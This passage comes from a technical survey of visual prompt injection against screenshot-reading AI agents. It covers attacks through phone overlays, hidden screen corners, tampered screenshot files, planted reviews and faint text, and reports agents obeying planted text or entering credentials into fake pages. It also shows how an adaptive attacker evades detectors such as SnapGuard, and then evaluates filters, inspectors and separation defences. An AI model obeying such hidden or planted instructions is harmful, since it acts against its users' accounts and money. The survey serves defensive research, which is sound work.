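One of Trail of Bits' attacks worked only because the text contained spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. A defender who sees one version of an attack fail has therefore learned little about whether slightly different versions would work.

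Browser extensions are another way in. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. So an agent can be at risk even on a website whose owner and visitors are all trustworthy.

### Other apps on the same phone

On a phone, the attack may come from an app that the user installed for another purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source frameworks for Android agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They assumed the phone already had a malicious app on it, but the app had no control over the operating system or the agent. They ran each attack 20 times per agent.

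| Entry point | What the malicious app needs | What the user sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent layer over the screen | Permission to draw over other apps | Usually nothing, if the type is small | Models read the text in nearly every trial |
| Rounded corners of the display | The same permission | Nothing | All five agents recognised the text |
| Camera cut-out | The same permission | Nothing | No separate result |
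| Saved screenshot file | Access to shared storage | Nothing | Models read the added text in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on four agents |
| Fake login page | Access to Android's accessibility service | A convincing copy of the real page | Agents entered the user's credentials in every trial |

Screenshots are full rectangles, so they include the areas missing from the display at its rounded corners and camera cut-out. If a corner has radius R, the width of the hidden strip at a distance y from the top edge is:

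w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, the corner radius R is 132 pixels, so the display cuts off about 77 pixels at each end of a row 12 pixels below the top edge. Only a few small words fit in that space. Together, the four corners hide about 15,000 of the screen's 2.46 million pixels, or 0.6%.

Corner text is invisible on the phone, whereas a person who looks closely may find faint text. But corner text can be solid black, so anyone who opens the saved screenshot on a computer can see it, while faint text may still go unnoticed.

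An attacker can also add text to the saved screenshot, in which case the text never appears on the phone's display. Four of the frameworks save each screenshot to a predictable place in shared storage, where another app can alter the file before the controlling computer collects it. MobA sends the image straight to the computer, so this attack doesn't work on it.

These results mostly show that text reached the models, not that agents obeyed it. For the corners, for example, Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent recognised the command. In one demonstration, AppAgent did obey. The user asked it to send a message to a contact, and it typed the attacker's text instead. Unsafe handling of the model's output then let the attack reach the controlling computer. The researchers don't give a success rate for the whole sequence.

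The researchers had difficulty reporting the flaws. They contacted vendors including Tencent and Alibaba, but the open-source projects weren't clearly the responsibility of the companies' security teams, and the project pages had no private channel for security reports. The researchers therefore sent their findings to public contacts and third-party reporting services, and allowed 90 days before publication where feasible. They promise to report any fixes in later versions of their paper, but have listed none so far. Anyone using one of these frameworks should check whether the current code still saves screenshots in shared storage, and should assume that the overlay and corner attacks still work unless a test shows otherwise.

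The findings may not apply to other phone agents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test phone makers' built-in assistants or any agent on an iPhone, where ordinary apps can't draw over one another in the same way. People who install apps only from well-vetted stores also face less risk.

### Posts, reviews and messages

An attacker doesn't need an app on the phone if the agent reads posts by strangers. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Software found places where users can write, such as reviews, comments and profiles. An AI model then wrote text for each place, and an image editor added it in the app's style. In the paper's opening example, a user wants reviews that mention battery life, but a planted review leads the agent to add the product to the cart instead.

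The text in these images counts as overlooked rather than hidden, because it is in plain view but looks like one more review among many. People rated the images 3.02 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 2.52 for an earlier attack. These ratings don't show whether a busy user would notice anything wrong.

The researchers made 1,111 altered screenshots and gave them to five models. An attack succeeded if the model's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

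| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% |

The app made more difference than the model. The average rate was 43% on Amazon, 35% on X and 20% on TikTok. Guo and colleagues link these differences to how much of the content on each app's screen comes from users.

In some of the successful attacks, the model may have misunderstood the task rather than obeyed the planted text. The researchers rejected planted text that read like an explicit command, and they chose user goals for which some user-written item was a plausible competing target, so a model could tap the wrong item by mistake. The difference hardly matters to someone whose agent buys the wrong product, but it matters to developers, because teaching a model to ignore commands wouldn't stop planted text that contains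 none.

The experiment also used edited pictures and tested only one action at a time. A real agent that adds the wrong item might detect the mistake on the next screen, or it might face several planted reviews in one session. None of the five models is a leading one today, and the researchers left out models built specifically to operate apps. The rates are evidence that ordinary posts can divert an agent, but they are not a good estimate of how often this would happen with current products.

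Private messages can also carry text that is invisible to people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide instructions in an image's colour channels and send the image through a messaging app. If the recipient opened it while an agent was running, the agent's next screenshot would include the instructions, without any malicious app on the phone. However, the researchers do not report testing this route, and messaging services often compress images, which could destroy differences of a few colour levels.

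### Files that users hand over

Users usually look at a picture or document before uploading it to an assistant. That doesn't protect them if the model receives something different from what they saw, as in Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack and Howard's algebra quiz.

Coding tools can open files that the user never chose. A developer who asks for help with a downloaded project may have read the code but not looked at every icon and diagram. If the tool passes images to its model, anyone who contributed an image to the project could use it to send the agent hidden text.

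### What attackers have done so far

The attacks described so far are researchers' demonstrations. Attackers and website owners also plant instructions for AI systems on the live web, but most published cases put them in page code rather than in pixels.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and results from two internet-scanning services for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the code, so a screenshot agent wouldn't receive them.

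Of the injections in the displayable part of a page, 2,397 used colour or contrast to hide the text. The researchers flagged any text with an accessibility contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1. That range includes text people can read easily, such as black text at 50% opacity on a white page. It also includes text in exactly the same colour as its background, which is invisible in a screenshot. Only text between these extremes could be both hard for a person to see and readable by a model, and the paper doesn't report how much there was.

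About 4,000 of the injections tried to protect a site's data from AI systems and 3,000 tried to identify bots, so many weren't attempts to harm users. Around 1,500 tried to manipulate someone's reputation. The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Commercial models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials (5 of 800), and small open models in 4.2%. The researchers didn't test complete agents.

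Injections are also rare on the web as a whole. The main search found them on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would find one about every three and a half years. But agents don't visit pages at random, and attackers can make a visit more likely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that pushed malicious pages up the search rankings. One imitated software documentation to run a payment scam. Both used page styling to hide the instructions from people, so they targeted agents that read a page's code.

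The case closest to a visual attack comes from Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. One drew words on a canvas, an area of a web page that holds pixels instead of text. Unit 42 notes that some AI systems can still extract such words with text recognition. It knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a working ad-checking system. A screenshot agent would receive the words only if the canvas appeared on the screen.

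Google and the security company Forcepoint also published evidence of injections on live pages in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month but left out social media. Forcepoint found ten sets of instructions whose aims included financial fraud and data destruction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

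None of these reports describes a confirmed attack through faint text in a screenshot. This is only slightly reassuring, because searching page code can't find words that exist only in an image. Khodayari and colleagues would have missed Brave's yellow picture even if thousands of websites had copied it. To measure how common such images are, researchers would have to render pages or download their pictures and look for low-contrast text.

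### An inventory for a shopping agent

Imagine an agent that buys household goods. It runs on the user's computer and captures the whole desktop, including a browser signed in to the user's email account and to an online marketplace with a saved payment card. The user asks the agent to find and order a replacement water filter for less than £30.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What the user sees | What the agent receives | What an attacker might want |
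|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photo | Any seller | The product, perhaps without noticing faint words | The photo and any faint words that survive resizing | The agent picks the attacker's filter |
| Reviews | Any customer | Ordinary text, mostly unread | All the reviews on the screen | The agent adds another item |
| Advertisement | Anyone who buys the space | A banner that is easy to ignore | The banner and all its small print | The agent pays at a fake shop |
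| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A message among many | The subject line, and the text if the agent opens it | The agent forwards private messages |
| Desktop notification | Anyone who can message the user | A box that soon disappears | The box, if it is there during a capture | The agent opens a malicious link |
| Browser extension | The extension's developer | A page that looks normal | The page with the extension's changes | The agent changes the delivery address |
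| Saved screenshots | Any program with access to the folder | Nothing | A picture that never appeared on the screen | The agent takes any action the attacker chooses |

The last column lists likely aims, but an attack could go beyond them. An instruction in a product photo could also make the agent open the user's email, just as a web page led Comet to Gmail in Trail of Bits' audit. In every row, the worst outcome is therefore the most harm the agent can do in the accounts it can reach. A Forcepoint researcher quoted by Infosecurity Magazine calls a browser AI "low-risk" if it can only summarise, but this agent has a payment card and an inbox.

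The rows differ more in how easily a stranger can reach them. Reviews, product photos and emails come first because almost anyone can post or send them without access to the user's computer. An attacker who uses reviews or photos doesn't need to know who the user is, since one planted item can reach every agent that looks for a water filter. Attacks through the extension or the screenshot folder require software on the user's machine. An attacker who already has software there may have simpler ways to steal from the user, although a program with few permissions could gain a lot by steering an agent that has many.

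Some entry points exist only because of how the operator set up the agent. If the agent captured just the browser tab, notifications from other programs would no longer reach it. If it kept screenshots in memory instead of saving them to disk, there would be no files for other programs to alter. The reviews and photos would still be entry points, because the agent has to look at them to compare products.

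A team can make a similar inventory for a real agent by recording a few normal sessions and marking who controls each region of each screenshot. The recording should consist of the images the model received. A video of the user's display could lose faint text to the camera or compression, and it would not show changes that another program made to a screenshot file after the capture.

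## Filtering the image before the model sees it

Input filtering changes, checks or rejects an image before the model receives it. A filter against hidden text can remove whatever a person couldn't see and pass on the rest, or detect hidden text and stop the agent.

Removing hidden text lets the agent keep working, but nobody learns that an attack took place. A filter that is too aggressive also deletes real content without warning. Detection leaves the image intact and gives the user or operator something to examine, but every false alarm interrupts the work.

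### Coarser grey levels

The simplest removal filter rounds pixel values to a larger step, so that nearly equal shades merge. Rounding down to multiples of eight, for example, reduces 256 grey levels to 32. Text at 250 on a white page at 255 vanishes, because both values become 248. But text at 245 on a background of 250 becomes more visible, because the two values round to 240 and 248. The difference grows from five levels to eight, and the Michelson contrast rises from about 2.3% to 3.7%.

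If the software rounds to the nearest multiple instead, the two results swap:

| Text and background | Rounding down | Rounding to the nearest multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 250 on 255 | 248 on 248, text gone | 248 on 255, seven levels apart |
| 245 on 250 | 240 on 248, eight levels apart | 248 on 248, text gone |

Two values that differ by d levels fall on different sides of a boundary in d/s of all possible positions, if the step s is larger than d. For a five-level difference and steps of eight, that is 62.5%. An attacker who knows the step can always pick a pair of shades that straddles a boundary. Larger steps let fewer pairs through but amplify the differences that remain. With steps of 64, a difference of a single level can become a difference of 64.

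A fixed filtering step treats each pixel separately and ignores the size and surroundings of the text, so it does not test whether a person would see that text. It can erase a large pale heading that a user would notice and sharpen small print that the user would miss.

### Blurring and compression

Like shrinking, blurring averages neighbouring pixels and weakens thin strokes more than thick ones. If a filter averages over 11 pixels in each row, a vertical stroke one pixel wide and five levels darker than the page becomes less than half a level darker, and disappears when the software rounds to whole numbers. But the same blur leaves a solid black stroke of that width only 23 levels darker than a white page, so ordinary small print almost disappears too. A faint stroke at least 11 pixels wide stays five levels darker than the page in its middle.

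JPEG compression has a similar weakness. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine patterns most heavily, so thin, faint strokes tend to disappear first. But at quality 50 with the standard brightness table, it rounds a block's average brightness in steps of only two grey levels, so a broad stroke five levels darker than the page would survive.

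Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on the injected document images that they had developed to trigger tool calls:

| Filter | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

The drop for GPT-5.5 is large, but the attacker had prepared the images for models without a filter and had no chance to revise them. Larger letters might restore much of the success rate. The text was also legible to people, so the results show how the filters affect print in general, not hidden text. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models still answered the user's question correctly, so we don't know how much the filters impair ordinary work.

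The strength of the blur matters a great deal. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models on harmful requests printed in 20-pixel letters. Under moderate blur, the Mistral model complied with 73.5% of the requests and the Claude model with 14.9%. Heavy blur cut these rates to 26.7% and 0.7%. But heavy blur would probably also make a screenshot agent much less useful, because the agent has to read menus, prices and labels in letters of about 20 pixels or smaller.

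### Contrast enhancement

Zhang and colleagues propose that phone agents enhance the contrast of each screenshot before the model processes it. They expect this to make faint text either visible or washed out. They describe the method as "partial protection" and didn't test it.

Which of the two happens depends on how the software adjusts the shades. If it stretches the range from 240 to 255 across the full scale, each level of difference becomes 17, and text at 250 on white becomes 170 on 255, which is easy to read. The model then receives a clearer copy of the attack, but the user sees no change because they're looking at the display, not the processed screenshot. If the software instead turns everything above 240 into pure white, it would erase this text but leave text five levels darker than a mid-grey background untouched.

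In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stopped working as the text faded. Making the text clearer might also make such attacks work again.

Contrast enhancement is therefore better suited to detection. The harness can send the enhanced copy to a checking program instead of the agent's model. *SnapGuard*'s detector uses a related step. It inverts every pixel brighter than 240, runs text-recognition software on both the original and the altered screenshot, and searches the combined text for phrases that request an action. Without the inversion, its detection rate fell from 66% to 57%.

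The cutoff at 240 has the same flaw as a fixed grey step. On a white page, the filter turns the background black and leaves text at 240 unchanged, so that text stands out sharply. But text at 250 is also above the cutoff, so it becomes 5 on a background of 0, still five levels apart. Black text at 5% opacity has a value of 242, so its difference from the background doesn't increase either. A better design would stretch the contrast separately in each small region, making a narrow range of shades readable on any background. This would also amplify the texture of photographs, which could produce false readings.

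### Masking the corners of a phone screen

A harness can paint over the parts of a phone screenshot that lie outside the physical display. Android reports the radius of the rounded corners and the position of the camera cut-out, so the harness can calculate which pixels to cover. This filter doesn't require estimating how well people see, because nobody can see those pixels.

The mask has only minor drawbacks. Android describes a cut-out as a rectangle, so masking a round camera hole may also cover a few visible pixels beside it. The harness also needs data on which phone took the screenshot and how the phone was oriented. Zhang and colleagues call masking a workaround, because the problem comes from the shape of the hardware, and suggest that future devices could give agents a record of which pixels are visible. They report no test of the mask, and it does not protect against text elsewhere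 on the screen.

### Character recognition and a text classifier

A defender can also extract the words from a screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR) and pass them to a classifier that detects injected instructions. This lets an agent use filters that developers built for text. The method fails if the OCR software misses text that the agent's model can read, or if the words look harmless out of context.

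*SnapGuard* compares several detectors on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, which include web screenshots and individual pictures:

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 66% | 9% | 1.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o, asked to find injections | 55% | 0% | 14.5 seconds |
| OCR with the best text-based method | 29% | 0% | About 80 seconds |
| JailGuard | 8% | 28% | 6.1 seconds |

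Four of the five text-based methods caught at most 7% of attacks. Even the best of the five, which uses another language model to find injected instructions, caught none of the malicious pop-ups. A large OCR model took up nearly all of the 80 seconds, and simpler software would be much faster. JailGuard, which was designed mainly for other kinds of attack, makes small changes to an image and checks whether a model's answers become inconsistent.

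SnapGuard wrongly flagged 4% of the individual pictures but 14% of the screenshots, so its average false-alarm rate understates the problem for agents that work from screenshots. If each screenshot had an independent 14% chance of being wrongly flagged, a task with 20 screenshots would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because consecutive screenshots look alike, but it would still be too high for most users.

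False alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose one screenshot in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million screenshots, SnapGuard's rates would produce 66 correct alarms and about 140,000 false ones. An operator who receives about 2,000 false alarms for every correct one will soon stop reading the alarms.

Some filters remove text instead of raising an alarm. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a test in which OCR software located all the writing in an image and another program blurred it. This was a strong defence for CLIP, a model that labels the main object in a picture, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.3 points. But unlike an object classifier, a screenshot agent needs the text that this filter removes.

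*QuISE* (2026) aims to edit only the text that is irrelevant to the user's question. This suits a question such as "What animal is this?" better than an open-ended task. An agent that compares products, for example, needs to read reviews, so a planted review could count as relevant and be left unedited.

### A second model as inspector

A second vision-language model can examine the screenshot and report anything that looks like an injection. It may recognise faint text that OCR software misses, and it can take the layout into account. But its results depend heavily on the type of attack. In the *SnapGuard* comparison, GPT-4o caught between 80% and 93% of attacks in five groups that used page content such as pop-ups, forms and comments, but at most 4% in the three groups that used subtle pixel changes.

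*WAInjectBench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the test categories, shows the same pattern. Detectors caught 84% to 100% of attacks that visibly altered a screenshot and 12% to 29% of those that made imperceptible changes. The imperceptible changes were mostly optimised noise, so the low figures don't measure how well an inspector would find faint text. Neither work reports a separate detection rate for faint text.

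In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a small image-captioning model to check pictures and blocked any in which it found a prompt. This cut the success rate of their attack on a GPT-4o agent from 68% to 21%. The captioning model had to process each picture separately, which made pages with many pictures slow. *AgentTypo* reports no false-alarm rate and doesn't test an attack adapted to this defense.

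Speed is a practical problem for all large inspectors. At 14.5 seconds per screenshot, inspection would add almost five minutes to a 20-step task. The SnapGuard paper cites research in which delays of more than four seconds made agents noticeably less pleasant to use. An operator could run the inspector only on screens with unfamiliar content, but it would then miss attacks on familiar sites.

When an inspection finds an injection, the harness has to block the image or cover the suspicious area to protect the agent. Chen and colleagues tested cleaning only the text. They had GPT-5-mini extract the text from each document and leave out any injections it found, then gave the agent's model this cleaned text together with the original image, which still contained the injection. The attack still succeeded in 38% of tasks on GPT-5.5, 19% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

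An inspector also reads the attacker's text, so the text could manipulate it. The harness should give the inspector no tools and accept only answers in a fixed format, such as a yes or no with a location. A manipulated inspector could then still miss an attack, but it would have no way to carry out the attacker's instructions.

### When the attacker adapts

A high detection rate on old attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who knows how it works. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visible pop-ups that resembled ordinary sign-in notices, security checks and permission requests. The button's harmful link was in the page's code but didn't appear in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a malicious file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission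 before the detector raised an alarm.

In the adaptive attack, an AI model used a description of the detector and the detector's feedback to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance, with at most ten attempts per page. Both this model and the agent were Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

| Detector | Screenshot agent, fixed attack | Screenshot agent, adaptive attack | Browser agent, fixed attack | Browser agent, adaptive attack |
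|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| WARD-2B, a small model trained to detect injections | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| LLaVA, asked to find injections | 92.0% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 95.9% |

The browser agent received a list of the page's interactive elements as well as the screenshot. Of these detectors, only SnapGuard gave much protection against the fixed attack, and most of that protection disappeared once the attacker adapted.

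SnapGuard's early success also came mostly from a check that doesn't read the pop-ups. The check measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across a screenshot and flags images with unusually low variation. It raised nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms, and on the browser agent, plain borders around the page had pushed most screenshots below the threshold. The attacker could choose a different background, so it probably evaded the check by making the page look busier. Faint text would hardly affect this measure because its edges are weak.

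After Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the detector WARD-2B on their attack pages, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups in the screenshot setting and 77% in the browser setting, compared with 1% before. They don't report an adaptive attack on the retrained version.

Better training can solve only part of this, because a detector that receives only the screenshot cannot distinguish a malicious pop-up from a genuine one that looks exactly the same. It would need other information, such as the address the button links to. Faint text is easier to detect in this respect because its faintness is itself a clue.

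### Comparing what the model receives with what a person sees

The most direct way to use that clue is to read the screenshot twice, once as the model receives it and once in a version reduced to what a person could see. Words that appear only in the first reading are hidden text. The method has five steps:

1. Take the image at the point where it goes to the model, after the harness has resized and compressed it.
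2. Make a copy that imitates human vision at the user's normal viewing distance. The software blurs fine detail, removes patterns whose contrast is too low for their size and covers the corners that the display cuts off.
3. Extract the text from both versions.
4. List the words that appear in the original but not in the reduced copy.
5. If the list contains a phrase, stop the agent and show the user the words and their location.

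If x is the original image, v(x) the reduced copy and R the program that extracts the text, the result is:

hidden words = words in R(x) that are missing from R(v(x))

The program R has to read faint text at least as well as the agent's model does. If the model can read a one-level difference and the program can't, the list will be empty and the attack will get through. The defender could stretch the contrast of the original before extracting its text, or use the same model for both readings. The second option requires two extra model calls per screenshot, and a model that obeys the hidden text might fail to transcribe it.

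Ordinary reading errors could cause false alarms. On a 500-word page, if the program independently misses each word in the reduced copy 0.1% of the time, at least one word will seem hidden 39% of the time. Raising an alarm only when several neighbouring words are missing would prevent most of these false alarms. An attacker could respond by spreading the hidden words across the page, although the model might then have more trouble understanding them.

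Step 2 is the hardest to get right because its threshold depends on text size, background and lighting, and the harness has no information about how bright the user's room is. A defender could calibrate the threshold with the human search test described earlier.

This method seems to have no published test, so it remains an unproven design. SnapGuard comes closest because it also reads two versions of each screenshot, but it merges the two texts and looks for suspicious phrases instead of using the difference between them as evidence. A test of the comparison method should report how often the method finds text at each opacity and how often it flags ordinary pages. It should also include an attacker who knows the threshold.

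Such an attacker would make the text just dark enough to appear in both readings. The method can therefore force an attacker to use text that a careful user could see, which helps if the user reviews the screen. It helps less if the agent runs unattended, and less still if the model obeys dark text as readily as pale text.

### Cross-checking against page code or the accessibility tree

Another option is to compare the text in the screenshot with the page's code or accessibility tree. Text that appears on the screen but in neither source must come from somewhere else, such as a picture or another app's overlay.

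On the web, this check would raise far too many false alarms. Product photos, scanned letters, charts, maps and logos often contain words that are absent from both sources. The check would flag the picture that carried hidden instructions to Comet, but it would also flag a photograph of a cereal box. It could work better in a phone app whose screens consist mainly of standard buttons and labels.

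Comparing the page's code with the screenshot would also miss faint text that an attacker writes as ordinary page text in a pale colour, because the words appear in both. The code allows a more exact test for this kind of text. It gives the colour of the letters and often of their background, so a program can calculate the contrast without having to recognise faint letters in an image. The program would need to render the page when the background is a photograph or several transparent layers overlap.

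The opposite mismatch, words in the code or tree that don't appear on the screen, can reveal hidden instructions. But websites legitimately include many such words for blind users, like picture descriptions and icon labels, so a program that flagged all of them would flag most well-built pages.

The accessibility tree can also carry an attack. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) tested two Android agent frameworks that rely mainly on the tree, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. In one experiment, an app showed harmless text on the screen and exposed an extra instruction only through the tree. The user asked for a summary of the visible content. The attack succeeded if the agent opened the phone's settings, found the software build number and disclosed it.

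| Framework and model | Successful attacks, tree only | Successful attacks, tree and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6 35B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | Not tested | 4 of 5 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 35B | Not tested | 2 of 5 |

In a small number of trials, screenshots showed no sign of protecting MobileRun from this attack. The models received both the tree and a screenshot without the instruction, and they still usually followed the tree, so giving a model two sources isn't enough to make it check one against the other.

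The attacks on MobileRun also used notifications, web pages, calendar entries and other content. Across all of them, screenshots lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to 62% when Gemma ran with a separate planning step, but raised it from 85% to 90% without that step. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest explicitly checking whether the tree matches the rendered screen, but they haven't evaluated such a check.

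A defender who adds such a check should keep it outside the agent's model. An ordinary program can compare the two lists of words and report only the mismatches to the operator. If the harness instead gives the tree to a model that previously worked only from screenshots, it opens a new route for hidden instructions.

### Faint text that belongs on the screen

Some faint text is legitimate. Empty form fields often contain a pale example of what to enter, and apps grey out buttons that the user can't press yet. Websites may also fade text in gradually, so a screenshot can capture ordinary text while it is almost transparent.

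An agent that loses this text can make mistakes. If a filter removes the pale "DD/MM/YYYY" from a date field, the agent may enter the month first and book the wrong day. If it removes the label of a disabled button, the agent may not detect that it has to accept the terms to continue.

How much a filter removes depends on its threshold. Black text at 38% opacity, a common setting for disabled labels, has a grey value of 158 on a white page and would easily survive rounding to steps of eight grey levels. But its contrast ratio is about 2.7 to 1, so a filter that removed everything below the 4.5 to 1 recommended for accessibility would erase it, even though people can read it.

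A defender can reduce these losses by removing only what is certainly invisible, such as pixels behind rounded corners, and using detection for everything else. When the detector finds pale text in a form field, it can compare the words with the field's label in the page code before interrupting anyone. It can also take a second screenshot a moment later, since text that is fading in will soon be dark. An attacker could imitate a form field or an animation, so these exceptions should apply only to short text that doesn't ask for an action.

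Even a perfect filter for invisible text would not stop injections that people can see. The planted reviews and posts in the study by Guo and colleagues were ordinary dark text, as were the pop-ups that defeated most of the detectors above.

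## Keeping screen content apart from instructions

With instruction-data separation, an agent may read anything on the screen but follows instructions only from its user and operator. If this worked perfectly, it wouldn't matter whether a person could see a piece of text, because the agent would treat any command on the page, whether in a planted review or in invisible print, as information and not carry it out. Developers try to achieve this by marking untrusted content, changing how the model responds to it, or keeping it away from the model that makes the decisions.

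### Marking untrusted content

The usual way to mark typed text is to put markers around it, a technique known as spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common version. The system prompt states that tool outputs will appear between two special markers and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. The harness then wraps every output in those markers. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each output. *LTBD* (2026) replaces ordinary markers with learned ones. Training changes only the numbers in the model that represent four markers, which are placed around the trusted instruction and the untrusted data.

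A marker shows where text came from but can't make the model act on that information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this point formally. It treats marking as a function that never turns two different texts into the same marked text. Such a function can be reversed, so for any model that follows a raw command, there is a possible model that follows the marked command in the same way. Whether spotlighting works therefore depends on the model, and defenders have to test it on the one they use.

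A harness can put markers around a screenshot too, but they enclose the whole image, which may show the user's calendar, a bank's genuine warning and a stranger's message together. The markers can therefore only indicate that nothing in the image is an instruction.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested labels of this kind on the document images that they had developed to trigger unauthorised tool calls. They also added warnings to the text that GPT-5-mini had extracted from each document:

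| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Extracted text without detected injections, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete extracted text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The prompt about tool calls helped two models a lot but GPT-5.5 hardly at all, even though it quoted an example of the phrasing the attack used. The warnings mattered more than removing injections. Filtering the text without a warning had left attack success rates at 19% for Opus 4.7 and 46% for Gemini. As in the tests of image filters, the attacker could not adapt, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

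A badly chosen defensive prompt can also make attacks more likely to succeed. In tests on a small open model, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *ARGUS* that a general warning about injection cut the attack success rate from 25% to 11%, while an order to ignore all instructions in the image raised it to 32%. They suspect that such prompts can draw the model's attention to the injected text.

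In a browser, a defender can separate content by source before it becomes pixels. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses the page's code to find content that outsiders control. The software replaces each such element with a labelled placeholder, such as "review" or "advertisement", before rendering the page for the agent. The agent never receives the masked text, so that text can't influence it, whatever its wording or colour. But the agent can't use the masked content either, which is a serious loss if the user wants to know what the reviews say. The method also depends on identifying every untrusted element correctly, and a desktop program or phone app may not have comparable code to search.

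### When text arrives as a picture

Putting text into an image can weaken the commands in it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, one typed and one in an image. For example, one instruction was to answer in French and the other was to answer in German. Every model followed the typed instruction more often, from about twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers attribute this to developers training models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples.

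They used the difference to build a defence called Pictionary, which converts every untrusted document and tool output into an image. They tested it with two automated attackers and seven human experts, who worked for 144 hours in total. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

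A screenshot agent already has this advantage if its user types the task. Pictionary adds nothing for such an agent, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues say it offers no protection against attacks that arrive as images. The advantage may also shrink as models change. When the researchers trained models on harmless instructions in images, the models became more likely to follow commands in images. A developer who trains a model to follow a handwritten to-do list could therefore unintentionally weaken its resistance to injection.

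In November 2026, Liu and colleagues examined which commands still work when a document arrives as page images. They made a text version and an image version of 191 documents, with the same facts, question and planted command in both. Each command asked the model to add a marker to its answer, reformat the answer or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table gives attack success rates for text, then for images:

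| Model | Add a marker | Reformat the answer | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |

Images lowered nearly every compliance rate, but the protection varied by model and command. Qwen followed the marker command in only 5% of trials but replaced its whole answer in 78%, so a tester who tried only the marker command would have considered it fairly safe. Gemini was more vulnerable to the marker command than to answer replacement.

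The protection also depended on how the command appeared. When the researchers put it on a separate page and worded it to refer to the user's question, Qwen added exactly the requested text in more than half of the trials. Larger type and higher-resolution images each raised the rate at which Qwen followed replacement commands by more than 25 percentage points. Sharper screenshots may therefore make an agent easier to command. Lower-resolution images gave some protection, but they also made Qwen's answers to ordinary questions worse.

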